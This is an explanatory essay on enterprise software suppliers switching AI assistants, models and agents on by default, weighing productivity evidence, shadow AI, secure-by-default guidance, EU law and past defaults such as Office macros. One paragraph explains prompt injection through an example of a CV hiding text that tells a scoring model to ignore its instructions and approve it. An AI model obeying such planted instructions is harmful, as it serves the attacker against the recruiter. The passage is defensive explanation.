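# AI features switched on by default in enterprise software: risks, responsibility and regulation

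## What it means to switch on an AI feature by default

Switching on an AI feature by default means releasing it already active for every customer who has not opted out, so a customer accepts it by doing nothing. Suppliers of workplace software increasingly release AI assistants, new AI models and software agents this way, inside products that organisations bought for email, documents or programming.

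### How cloud software reaches an organisation

Much workplace software runs on the supplier's computers, and staff use it through a browser or a small program on their own machines. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this arrangement software as a service. The supplier pools its machines to serve many customers at once. Under this definition, the customer does not control the servers, the operating system or "even individual application capabilities", except possibly some limited configuration settings.

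Each organisation has a tenant, its own separate account and data within the shared service. Microsoft creates one when an organisation buys licences for a product such as Microsoft 365, its suite of email, document and meeting software. A licence entitles a person to particular features, so two colleagues in one tenant may have different tools. An administrator controls the tenant's settings, usually through a web console, and can turn many features on or off for everyone or for chosen groups.

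Because the supplier hosts the product, it can change the product while people are using it. Barber, a manager in Microsoft's change management team, conceded in 2026 that AI was developing faster than traditional change management could handle. That April, Microsoft (2026) introduced three release audiences, starting with features of Copilot, its AI assistant. Standard release, the default, delivers a feature as soon as it is generally available. Deferred release delivers eligible major features 30 days later, and the Frontier programme gives volunteers early previews. Microsoft decides which features can be deferred, does not let administrators defer features individually, and may apply some tenant-wide changes to all users at once.

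Suppliers usually announce a change before making it. Microsoft does this through the Message Center, a bulletin for administrators. The notice window is the time between the day a customer can first decline a change and the day it takes effect.

### Defaults and unconfigured settings

A feature is default-on when it is active for customers who have made no choice about it. This arrangement is called opt-out because the customer must act to stop the feature, whereas an opt-in feature stays off until the customer turns it on. The switch in the administrator's console can look the same in both cases. The difference matters for an organisation whose administrator never saw the notice, or saw it and has not yet decided, because an opt-out feature will run there and an opt-in feature will not.

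A setting is unconfigured when no administrator has recorded a choice for it. The supplier decides how the software treats such a setting, and can change that decision later. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts programmers' code and sells a coding assistant also named Copilot, has treated some unconfigured settings as off and others as on. In November GitHub (2025) confirmed that where an enterprise had left a Copilot policy unconfigured, the matching policy in its member organisations would default to Disabled. Under GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026), an unconfigured AI model becomes available to users, with some exceptions, unless an administrator has turned the general policy off.

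It can be hard to tell whether an administrator chose a setting or simply left it at the default. In SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites and document libraries, the setting that governed an AI assistant was originally "NoSites" by default, which kept the assistant off everywhere. Topedia Blog's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites* reported that Microsoft planned to change the default to "AllSites" from mid-June 2026 while honouring existing opt-outs. An administrator who checked the setting in May would have seen "NoSites" whether a colleague had chosen it or Microsoft had. Tobias Asböck, the systems engineer who writes the blog, therefore advised administrators who had never touched the setting to issue the "NoSites" command anyway, so that the system would record an explicit choice. In September, Asböck (2026) reported in *Microsoft plans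 to enable Copilot in SharePoint on all sites* that Microsoft would stop honouring existing tenant settings, including these opt-outs, after 1 November.

Defaults can also differ between customers of the same product. A Microsoft setting lets Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint use models from the AI developer Anthropic. In the European Union, the EFTA states and the United Kingdom, this setting is on by default for tenants created after 25 March 2026. Administrators of older tenants there have to check which default applies to them.

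### What a default can switch on

"AI is on by default" can refer to at least six different things, and an organisation might welcome one of them and refuse another.

The most visible form of default activation is an app installed on the employee's computer. Microsoft (2025) announced in September 2025 that it would automatically install the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows devices that already had Microsoft 365 desktop programs. After revising the notice several times, it scheduled the rollout for mid-June to mid-July 2026, excluded customers in the European Economic Area, and said that all other customers would get the app unless an administrator opted out. The app gives staff a place to open Copilot, but what they can do there depends on their licence and other settings.

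A chat assistant can also be built into a program people already use. Google switches on its Gemini assistant by default in Gmail, Docs, Meet and other services in Workspace, its office suite. Administrators on certain editions can turn it off for individual services. But even with Gemini off in Drive and Docs, a user can still ask Gemini in Gmail about a spreadsheet they own.

An assistant can work from the web and whatever the user pastes in, so giving it access to company data is a further step. Work IQ is the layer that lets Microsoft's Copilot draw on an organisation's emails, files, chats and meetings. Microsoft turns it on by default for anyone with a Copilot add-on licence, and the user can switch it off at any time. *Disabling Copilot Chat and Work IQ Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes how administrators can disable the chat for all users or remove only the Work IQ capabilities from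 those with premium licences.

A large language model generates the assistant's text, and a supplier can add or replace models without changing what users see on screen. A new model may also involve a new company. In data protection law, a processor handles personal data on a customer's behalf, and a subprocessor is another company that the processor brings in. Berry (2026), of the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, explains that Microsoft can run OpenAI's models on its own Azure cloud or send requests to computers that OpenAI operates. The second option makes OpenAI a subprocessor. According to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), this option was enabled automatically for eligible customers on 24 July, after 15 days' notice.

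An agent carries out steps itself, whereas a plain chat assistant returns text for a person to use. Copilot in SharePoint is both, since a licensed user with editing rights can have it organise libraries, build sites and create or update documents. GitHub's assistant has an agent mode that can make changes across a code project from inside the programmer's editor. GitHub enabled this mode for all users before administrators had a policy to control it. It then released the policy already set to Enabled, saying this was to avoid disruption.

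Finally, a default can let the supplier use customers' data to train models or improve products. Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira and the shared workspace Confluence, sets different defaults for different plans. According to its *Data contribution settings*, the contribution of "in-app data", broadly what staff put into the products, is on by default for Free and Standard customers and off for Premium and Enterprise customers, and all of them can change it. The contribution of metadata, which describes that content and its use, is on by default for every plan. Enterprise customers can switch it off, but for everyone else it is a condition of the service. Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* says that these settings took effect on 17 August 2026 and that the company's privacy measures include de-identifying and aggregating the data. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and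 Terms of Service* (2026) made training on Copilot interactions the default for individual plans and excluded business plans.

### How a workplace assistant answers a question

Suppose an employee asks Copilot what her company agreed with a supplier about delivery dates. The language model was not trained on the company's contracts, so Copilot has to find the relevant ones before it can answer. In this step, called grounding, Copilot searches through Microsoft Graph, a set of services that gives programs access to an organization's documents, emails, calendars and meetings, and adds what it finds to her request.

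Microsoft states that Copilot searches only data that the person asking already has permission to see. In the example, it can use an email that the employee received and a contract in a folder open to her team, but not a file that only the finance director can open. This rule protects a file only if its permissions are narrow enough. Many organisations overshare to some degree, leaving files open to more staff than need them, and an assistant can find a file that the employee had permission to read but would never have come across.

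Copilot then sends the enlarged request to the model, which generates a response. The response goes through another round of processing before the employee sees it. In this round, Microsoft includes further grounding lookups, checks for security, compliance and privacy, and a step that generates commands for the app. The answer then appears in the app, and the exchange stays in the employee's chat history until she deletes it.

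Grounding uses data differently from training. It adds a document, such as a contract, to a request so that the model can answer one question, and the model itself does not change. Microsoft says it does not train public models on a company's data. If the supplier offers a separate switch for each use, an organisation can allow grounding and refuse training, or the reverse.

Some requests require the assistant to act as well as write text. Sanfilippo's *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Architecture* gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to create a Jira ticket for the changes outlined in Jim's last email, due by the next maintenance date. The model responds with a tool call, a structured instruction that names a tool and fills in the details, and the surrounding software executes it. This call changes something in another system, so a mistake can have effects before anyone has read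 the answer.

Grounding also brings in text that outsiders wrote, such as incoming emails and shared documents, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, so that the system serves the attacker. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as a single run of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix this weakness, and advises designers to limit what a misled system can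 do.

Data loss prevention (DLP) rules keep labelled or sensitive data from going where it should not. In Copilot, administrators can use them to block requests that contain, for example, credit card numbers, and to keep the content of files with a label such as "Highly Confidential" out of answers. DLP checks the text that a user types into a request but cannot scan a file uploaded with it. Microsoft also released the control for labelled files switched off, leaving administrators to write the rules. The assistant could therefore have access to a tenant's company data from the start, before anyone has set up this safeguard.

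### From separate purchase to default

In 2023 an organisation typically acquired a workplace assistant by deciding to pay for one. Microsoft sold Copilot for Microsoft 365 as an add-on licence. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, dates Copilot's launch to 42 months earlier, which puts it in March 2023. Having to choose to buy it hardly guaranteed safety, and Redmond calls the lack of guardrails at the time "staggering". From late 2025 more new features were switched on by default. In December Microsoft gave administrators a control for Anthropic's models that was on from the first day for most commercial tenants outside the EU, EFTA and the UK, and the models themselves followed from 7 January (Topedia Blog, *Reminder*, 2026). The Copilot app and the OpenAI models followed that summer. GitHub replaced the manual approval of each new model with a single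 opt-out (*Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude models are due to be switched on for EU and EFTA tenants on 9 December, according to Runbook Lab's *Claude in Copilot on by default 9 December*. Organisations still pay for many of these products, but they now often decide to buy them well before a given feature exists.

People disagree about what a supplier may infer from a customer's silence. One view is that an organisation that subscribes to a constantly updated service has agreed to let it change, that its staff gain from new tools without waiting for an administrator, and that an off switch is enough for those who object. The opposing view is that a feature that reads company files, involves another company or acts on a user's behalf changes the customer's risks, so the supplier should get approval from somebody with authority before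 switching it on. GitHub has expressed parts of both views. Its *About default availability of Copilot models* presents the default as a way for users to benefit from the latest models "without the need for administrator intervention". In August 2026, as it began enforcing that default, GitHub said it was considering whether to require an explicit decision from customers, so that every policy would reflect an intentional choice rather than an inferred one.

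## The case for switching features on by default

GitHub and Microsoft explain their default-on features in short release notices, help pages and blog posts. Put together, these explanations make an argument with five premises:

1. When an administrator has to approve every feature or model by hand, staff wait for tools that would help them.
2. The assistant can see only what the person using it may already see.
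3. The contract and data terms that the customer has already accepted also cover the new feature.
4. An administrator who objects can switch the feature off.
5. Staff who cannot get an approved AI tool will use an unapproved one.

If all five are true, most customers get what they would have chosen anyway, but sooner, and the rest can still refuse. The fifth also makes waiting risky, because staff may be putting company data into other tools in the meantime.

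### The suppliers' reasons

GitHub now regards manual approval of each new model as unnecessary work. It gave a similar reason for dropping the step on individual plans in *Simplified Copilot model enablement experience for individual users* (2026), which says that immediate access to new models "reduces friction and removes ambiguity". Copilot in Viva Glint, Microsoft's employee survey tool, had controls both inside Glint and in the wider Viva suite. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would remove the Glint controls and set Copilot to on there, saying this "removes unnecessary admin friction". Customers might have wanted some of that control, since Glint had separate settings for each survey programme and each role. Administrators can still restrict Copilot by user or group.

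Speed is a better reason than tidiness for switching features on by default. In *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, Lamanna (2026) argues that AI is moving fast and that the best model for a task can change. Lamanna runs Copilot at Microsoft, so he is not neutral, but new models do come out quickly. In one weekly bulletin in November, GitHub (2026) announced two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. An organisation whose review takes three months could easily approve a model after a better one has come out.

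Microsoft relies on each person's existing permissions to control access to data, although these do not protect files that have been shared too widely. It told Glint customers that using only existing Glint data and honouring current permissions made privacy, security and works council review "much simpler" than approving Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Anthropic's models are the clearest example of the contract premise. Before January 2026, an administrator who wanted them in Copilot had to accept Anthropic's own commercial terms and data processing agreement. Microsoft then took Anthropic on as a subprocessor, which brought the models under Microsoft's Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum. The argument is that the customer has nothing new to approve because there are no new terms to sign.

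To their credit, both suppliers have sometimes kept a feature off when their usual terms did not cover it. Microsoft left Anthropic's models off for most European customers while the models were outside its EU Data Boundary, a commitment to store and process data within the EU and EFTA. It plans to switch them on by default for those customers on 9 December, following Lamanna's announcement that the models would come inside the boundary by the end of the year. GitHub never applies its default-on setting to models outside its data retention agreement, and it left Claude Fable 5.2, which requires data retention, off for business customers.

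GitHub has not held to this everywhere. In August, GitHub (2026) said that no earlier than 28 September it would merge its web chat, mobile chat and cloud agent into a single Copilot experience that is on by default. With the merger, GitHub will keep chat data for the life of the account instead of 28 days. A customer who does nothing therefore accepts the longer retention period along with the new product.

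The off switch is meant for everyone else. GitHub gave administrators 28 days to set the model policy before it took effect, and promised to preserve explicit choices. It then planned to extend the same approach from models to other features. According to *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, a guide for administrators from the consultancy Convective, unconfigured features were due to be switched on that day, while previews would stay opt-in and existing choices would stand. Administrators could pick enabled, disabled or "let organizations decide". But an off switch only works if it is easy to find and stays where the administrator left it. Microsoft's plan to stop honouring earlier SharePoint opt-outs counts against the second condition.

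### How much time workplace assistants save

The more useful a tool is, the more an organisation loses by delaying it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot and half kept their existing tools for six months. The researchers measured the results from activity logs, which record time spent on email, in meetings and in documents but not the content of the work.

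Workers had been spending an average of 11.7 hours a week on email, and those given a licence spent 1.3 hours less. The 1.3-hour figure includes the 10% who never opened Copilot. The researchers estimated a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31%, for people who became regular users because they were given a licence, with regular use defined as using Copilot in at least half of the weeks. That estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time, because it attributes the whole difference between the two groups to regular users. Workers answered about as many email threads as before.

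Time spent in meetings, by contrast, did not change on average, even though workers used Copilot more in Teams, Microsoft's meeting program, than in any other application. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found as many firms where meeting time fell significantly as firms where it rose. Documents with several contributors were finished about 25% sooner when the main editor used Copilot regularly, but across all documents the researchers could not rule out that Copilot made no difference.

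The 1.3-hour figure is more useful for judging a default, because a default gives everyone access but doesn't make them use the feature. In the last two months of the experiment, only about 37% of licence holders used Copilot in a given week. Use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at the lowest firm to 75% at the highest, and a worker's firm predicted use much better than their industry did. Dillon and colleagues suggest that training or management may explain the gap, though they could not measure either. If they are right, switching a feature on will not by itself give a customer the full benefit.

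Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, and Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms. Random assignment still makes the comparison between workers trustworthy, but the firms were not typical, since all of them were keen to try Copilot early. The study also did not measure productivity directly, and spending an hour less on email is a gain only if the worker does something useful with the time.

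*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (UK Department for Business and Trade, 2025) found no evidence that the time Copilot saved had improved productivity. The department gave out 1,000 licences for three months, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, and asked licence holders to keep a diary of their use for a week. Of the 32% who responded, 72% were satisfied or very satisfied. They reported small time savings on most kinds of task, the largest on written work, but scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot. The evaluation counted time against Copilot when someone discarded its output or did a task only because they had the tool, which is stricter than asking people how much time they saved. Colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement in productivity either.

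*An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) is newer and more favourable. It compared survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users with those from 2,535 staff without a licence. After adjusting for differences such as job role and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Over a five-day week that is about an hour and a half, close to the email saving in the randomised experiment, although the two studies counted different work. The department relied on people's own estimates and had no measurements from before the trial. It also gave licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, so some of the difference may come from who wanted Copilot rather than from Copilot itself.

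So the benefit is probably real, modest on average and very uneven. These trials had all ended by March 2025, and Microsoft has added newer models since, so Copilot may well save more now than the figures suggest.

However, none of the three studies tested a default. Each gave a licensed assistant to people in an organisation that had decided to try it. The benefit of a default is the extra time workers have a feature before the customer would have switched it on. Suppose an administrator takes four weeks to approve a whole assistant. At 1.3 hours a week, each worker with a licence loses about five hours of potential time savings on email, which is a substantial loss across a large company. But when the feature is a new model inside an assistant that staff already use, they lose only the difference between the old model and the new one, which these studies did not measure. The evidence is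 therefore stronger for products that customers choose to buy than for many of the changes that suppliers now make by default.

### Whether defaults reduce shadow AI

Shadow AI, the use of AI tools that an employer has not approved, gives suppliers a security argument for switching features on by default, as well as a productivity one. In *Employees can bring Copilot from their personal Microsoft 365 plans to work*, Baroudi (2025) writes for Microsoft that employees everywhere are bringing their own assistants to work, which can be good unless nobody has vetted the tools. An employee who pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account may be sending it to a company that has no agreement with the employer. If the alternative is a built-in assistant under the employer's own contract, leaving that assistant off could make the data less safe.

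Staff probably do not wait for permission to use AI. Dillon and colleagues cite surveys by other economists in which 41% of Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023, and 24% of US workers had used generative AI at work by August 2024. In surveys, workers also report more AI use than firms do, which suggests that many people start before their employer has a policy. The percentages are now old and include both approved and unapproved use.

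Microsoft has surveyed UK workers specifically about unapproved tools. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that 41% of respondents said they used the same AI tools at work as at home, and only 32% were worried about leaks of customer and company information. Microsoft sells a remedy for the problem it was measuring, so there is more reason to be cautious about these numbers than about the economists' surveys.

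None of these figures shows that default-on tools reduce unapproved use. Testing that claim would mean comparing unapproved use in similar organisations with and without the default, or before and after it. The randomised Copilot experiment had nearly the right design, but its logs covered only Microsoft's products, so workers in either group may also have used ChatGPT without the logs recording it. The survey also gives a reason to doubt the claim. Respondents most often said they used outside tools out of habit, and that habit may continue after a Copilot button appears in Word.

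Even if an approved tool does draw people away from unapproved ones, an organisation can provide it without relying on features switched on by default. In April 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff the free version of Copilot, which can hold a conversation and draft text but is not integrated with the department's data. That removed much of the temptation to use unapproved tools and left the wider rollout of the data-connected version as a separate decision. The shadow AI argument is a strong reason to offer staff a decent chat tool quickly, but a much weaker reason to connect that tool to company files or let it act on a user's behalf. It is most persuasive for small organisations where nobody has time to choose a tool, because without a default they may have no approved tool at all.

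Microsoft has also taken the argument beyond defaults. Since October 2025, employees have been able to use Copilot from a personal subscription on work documents, even if their employer has not bought it. Neowin's *Microsoft is endorsing the use of personal Copilot in workplaces* describes this as Microsoft's safer alternative to unvetted tools, with the work account's permissions still controlling access to files, and reports that it frustrated IT administrators. On a page for users, Microsoft says IT keeps full visibility and control, "so there's no shadow AI". But shadow AI means AI that the employer has not approved, and a supplier cannot approve its own product on the employer's behalf. Personal Copilot works on these documents only if the employer allows more than one account in the Office apps. An employer that has never looked at this setting has not approved personal Copilot, unlike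 one that allows multiple accounts in order to let it in.

### The commercial motive

Suppliers also make money when people use their products. GitHub charges businesses for each Copilot seat, which includes some usage, and charges extra for usage above that allowance. In the August notice announcing the merged Copilot, GitHub also said it would raise the default effort level for automated code review from "Lite" to "Balanced" on 28 September. Organisations already using Lite by default had to select it explicitly to keep it. GitHub left its prices and spending controls unchanged and advised customers to check how the new level might affect their usage. If Balanced reviews use more of the allowance, some customers will start paying for extra usage sooner because of a setting they did not choose.

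The link to revenue is often less direct. Microsoft said that installing the Copilot app automatically would help users "easily discover and engage with" its features, and people who get used to a free feature may later want a paid one. Copilot in Viva Glint needs no separate Copilot licence, but Microsoft still urged administrators to keep it enabled for all Glint users to benefit from future enhancements.

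None of this refutes the case for defaults. A company that has built something useful has a legitimate reason, as well as a commercial one, to want people to use it, and the supplier's earnings don't affect whether the five premises are true. The reliability of the email savings found in the randomised experiment depends on the experiment's design, and would be no greater if a university had paid for it. Nor does revenue explain every default. GitHub left Claude Fable 5.2 off by default for business customers, although it had good reason to want them to try a new model.

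The supplier's motive matters more where a claim rests mainly on the supplier's word, as the claim that defaults reduce shadow AI currently does. The motive is also a reason for customers to start by checking the defaults that increase metered usage. Supplier and customer both gain from an assistant that saves time, but the supplier gains from extra metered usage even if it wasn't worth paying for.

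## The case for leaving features off until the customer decides

Even a well-meaning supplier cannot know what data each customer holds or what duties that customer owes to other people. A feature can also put an organisation at risk when nobody there uses it, and whoever introduces a risk should have to justify it. Few customers ever change a default, as research in other fields supports, so most end up with whatever the supplier chose. If these points are right, a new feature should stay off until somebody with authority over the tenant turns it on.

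### What the supplier cannot know

A law firm may have promised a client not to pass its documents to any company the client has not approved. When Microsoft made OpenAI a subprocessor in July, such a firm had 15 days to see the notice, realise that the promise applied and opt out. Microsoft could not have known about the promise. It also usually cannot know that an employer has agreed to consult its works council before introducing new tools, or that a folder shared too widely contains everyone's salaries.

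Suppliers already vary their defaults according to what they know about customers. Microsoft left Anthropic's models off for most European customers, and Atlassian sets different data defaults for different plans. Both companies accept, in doing this, that the right default depends on the customer. But region and plan are crude guides, because a law firm and a furniture shop in the same city can have the same licence even though the law firm's mailboxes hold confidential client information.

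The supplier knows more than the administrator about the product, such as how it tested a model and where requests go. But a sound decision also requires the customer's knowledge of its own data, which is much harder to share. Microsoft can publish what it knows about Copilot, whereas a law firm can hardly send Microsoft its client contracts. That is a good reason for the customer to make the final decision.

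A threat model is a record of the most likely attacks on a product and the defences against them. In its playbook for small firms, the EU's cybersecurity agency advises manufacturers to update theirs when a release involves new sensitive data or a major change of supplier (ENISA, 2026). Customers have the same reason to review the risks when an assistant gains access to their email or starts using another company's models. If these changes are opt-in, customers can finish that review before turning them on.

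Opt-out also creates work for organisations that don't want the feature. They have to read the notice, find the setting and switch it off, then do the same for the next feature. Most administrators manage products from several suppliers, which adds to the number of notices they have to handle. Under opt-in, only organisations that want a feature have to assess it, and they can choose when.

### Secure by default

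Security agencies call a product "secure by default" if it is safe as delivered, without the customer having to change settings. The best-known statement of this principle is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in April 2023 with nine partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. The first of its three core principles is that the burden of security should not fall solely on the customer, the National Law Review reported. The agencies asked manufacturers to "take ownership of improving security outcomes for customers", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *CISA Publishes International Guidance on Implementing Security by Design*. On its campaign web page, *Secure by Design*, CISA complains that the burden now rests "disproportionately on the shoulders of consumers and small organizations".

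The agencies revised the guidance in October 2023. *Guidance Secure by Design Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk Overview*, a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, lists six secure-by-default practices in the new version. Manufacturers should eliminate default passwords, test products in the field, discourage unsafe legacy features, show alerts that people will notice and supply secure configuration templates. They should also shorten the hardening guide, the list of steps a customer must take to make a product safe. Copilot does poorly on this last point, because a careful customer has to write its own DLP rules for labelled files and then find and fix overshared files.

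However, none of the six practices is to leave new features off, so a supplier could reasonably argue that an assistant limited to each user's existing permissions is already secure as delivered. That argument is harder to make under ENISA's playbook, which recommends disabling by default any feature that is "not essential for the core functionality of the product". Its example is a web server's optional file-sharing module, which should stay off until the user opts in. People used email for decades without an assistant, so it is hard to call one essential to an email program, although a supplier that now markets its whole suite around the assistant might disagree. ENISA wrote the playbook for small manufacturers and does not offer it as legal guidance.

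Software can be secure by default with some features switched on. ENISA wants automatic security updates on from the start, and CISA wants products to come with logging and multi-factor authentication (a second check at sign-in) at no extra cost. This is consistent with leaving a new AI assistant off, because the assistant gives the software new abilities, while a security update reduces a risk the customer already has.

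CISA's guidance was never binding, and its future became less certain in 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the two officials who led the campaign, were leaving the government. TechCentral.ie's *CISA's Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* quotes the acting director, Bridget Bean, as promising that CISA's approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles. Companies have continued to sign the campaign's voluntary pledge. CISA at one point counted more than 200 signatories, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) put the number at 367 in June. Signing commits a company only to a good-faith effort towards seven goals, so the number is weak evidence that products have changed. Lord and Zabierek, now at the Software Safety Institute, contributed to the public consultation on ENISA's playbook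 in Europe, where the principle has become law.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), manufacturers must supply products "with a secure by default configuration" and let users reset them to their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product. Manufacturers must also limit attack surfaces and process only the data necessary for the product's intended purpose. Violating these requirements can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

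Manufacturers apply these requirements according to their own assessment of cybersecurity risk, and the Act does not list features that must be off by default. ENISA's rule about non-essential features is one interpretation of a secure default, and a manufacturer that judged an assistant's risks to be small could argue for another. Administrators may benefit more from a less prominent provision that requires manufacturers, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from updates that add functions. An organisation could then refuse a new assistant and still receive the latest security fixes.

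Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, but the requirement for a secure default configuration does not apply until 11 December 2027. Products placed on the market before that date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, from July 2026, introduced non-binding guidance on questions such as what counts as a substantial modification. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an update can count if it introduces cybersecurity risks missing from the original risk assessment, for example by materially altering data flows. An update that starts sending a customer's documents to a language model might well meet that test.

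Whether the Act covers a cloud service depends largely on how people reach it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that an app users download and install is covered, but a web application they use only through a browser is not, unless it supports a covered product. Orrick, another law firm, likewise concludes in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that software running remotely regularly falls outside the Act. The Act does cover cloud processing that an installed product needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed that processing or is responsible for it.

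The Act would probably cover the Copilot app that Microsoft installs on Windows, along with the Microsoft servers it relies on. It probably would not cover the same assistant in a browser, or Gemini in the web version of Gmail. It is less clear whether it would cover a model that another company runs, because the Act excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. A separate EU directive on network security, NIS2, applies to cloud providers, but it mainly covers how they manage their own security and report incidents. So the strongest legal requirement for secure defaults is a year away and will not cover much of the software in which suppliers are now switching on AI.

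### Data protection by default

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers cloud services, but its rule on defaults binds the customer more directly than the supplier. Article 25(2) requires the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data, to ensure that by default it processes only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data the controller collects, how far it processes them, how long it keeps them and who can access them. For staff email and documents, the controller is normally the employer.

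An employer therefore has to answer for defaults that it did not set. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, advises a controller that uses off-the-shelf software to assess its risks and switch off any function that has no legal basis or does not fit the purposes of the processing (*Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default*, 2020). Controllers should also be able to show that their measures work, according to datepersonale.md's *Guidelines on Data Protection by Design & Default*.

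For example, GitHub's merged Copilot stores chats for longer. Storage time is one of the four things that Article 25(2) covers, so the employer would need a reason for the longer period, and GitHub's change to the default is unlikely to be enough.

Under Article 25(2), the data processed by default must be necessary for a specific purpose, but an organisation that has not decided to use an assistant has no purpose to test the data against. Leaving the feature off lets the employer choose a purpose and then decide how much data the assistant needs. If it is on by default, an employee may use it on colleagues' personal data before anyone has considered either question.

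Still, Article 25 of the GDPR does not ban default-on assistants. An assistant that nobody uses may process no personal data, and an employer can review a feature during the notice window and find it justified. A supplier that uses customers' data for its own purposes, such as training models, may become a controller and owe the Article 25 duty directly. When an assistant uses customers' data only to answer their prompts, the article gives employers a strong reason to want features off by default but does not clearly oblige suppliers to deliver them that way.

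### Two defaults that Microsoft changed

Microsoft has twice switched off a widely installed feature because attackers were exploiting it. The older example is its web server, Internet Information Services, which was installed and running by default in Windows 2000 Server. An organisation that bought the system to share files or printers could be running a web server without knowing it. In June 2001 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in an indexing component that came with the web server. The following month the Code Red worm, a program that copied itself from one machine to the next, began exploiting the flaw and infected hundreds of thousands of computers. It could infect an unpatched server over the internet without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. People who did not know they had a web server had little reason to patch it.

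The Code Red worm is the clearest case of an unused feature causing harm. In most editions of Windows Server 2003, Microsoft left the web server out of the default installation, so administrators who wanted it had to add it. It is hard to tell how much the new default helped, because Microsoft also redesigned the web server itself for that release.

Better measurements exist for Office macros, which are small programs stored inside documents. Attackers had long emailed people documents with malicious macros and tricked them into letting the macros run. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would disable an old type called XL4 by default, and in February 2022 that it would block the newer VBA type in files from the internet. Wixey welcomed the change in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, written for the security company Sophos. Microsoft briefly rolled the change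 back that July.

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* found that attackers' use of both types of macro fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, based on the attack campaigns the email security company tracks. Computer Weekly reports Proofpoint's counts for VBA macros, which fell from just under 70 campaigns in the first month to just over 21 in the last.

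Many attackers changed methods. Information Security Buzz reports that, over the same period, Proofpoint saw the use of ISO files, which package a whole disk as one file, rise by over 150%, and the use of LNK files, which are Windows shortcuts, rise by 1,675%. Both file types can get around the macro block. Security Affairs' *Threat actors use new attack techniques after Microsoft blocked macros by default* reports that at least ten groups had started using LNK files since February 2022.

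The size of the effect is uncertain because Proofpoint's comparison starts before the blocks took effect, so part of the fall may come from attackers preparing for them or changing methods for other reasons. The 1,675% rise may also be from a very low starting point. The figures count campaigns rather than victims, so they don't show whether fewer organisations suffered a breach. The default probably made macros much less useful to attackers, but it is much less clear that it made customers safer overall.

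Microsoft's new default blocked VBA macros only in files from the internet, where the danger was greatest and most people had the least need for macros. A finance team could go on using the macros in its own spreadsheets.

### Whether an assistant is like a macro

The best reply to these precedents is that the features were of little use to most people who had them. Few offices needed a web server they had never asked for, and few people needed to run macros in a stranger's document. An AI assistant may be much more useful, as the time saved on email in the randomised Copilot experiment suggests.

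The claim that unused features carry risk is also weaker for a chat assistant than it was for a web server. The web server in Windows 2000 responded to anyone who could reach it, whereas a chat assistant usually does nothing until a user asks it something. Some risk remains, since an agent may run automatically and an intruder who takes over an employee's account can use the assistant to search the company's files.

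The reply argues successfully against a rule that every non-essential feature should be switched off at first, but it gives much less support for letting the supplier decide. In the Copilot experiment, use varied so widely between firms that an assistant could be almost unused in one company and part of everyday work in another. An administrator who knows the staff has a better chance than the supplier of judging how much their company will use it.

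Few customers change defaults, which is a problem for opt-in as well as opt-out. If suppliers left assistants off, many organisations that would benefit would never turn them on, especially small ones with nobody to manage the settings. This is probably the biggest drawback of opt-in, but suppliers could reduce it by asking administrators to choose on or off during set-up. ENISA recommends this approach for critical security features, which it says should be part of the initial set-up instead of hidden in a menu. The explicit decision that GitHub said it was considering would work in much the same way. Some administrators would still click through without reading.

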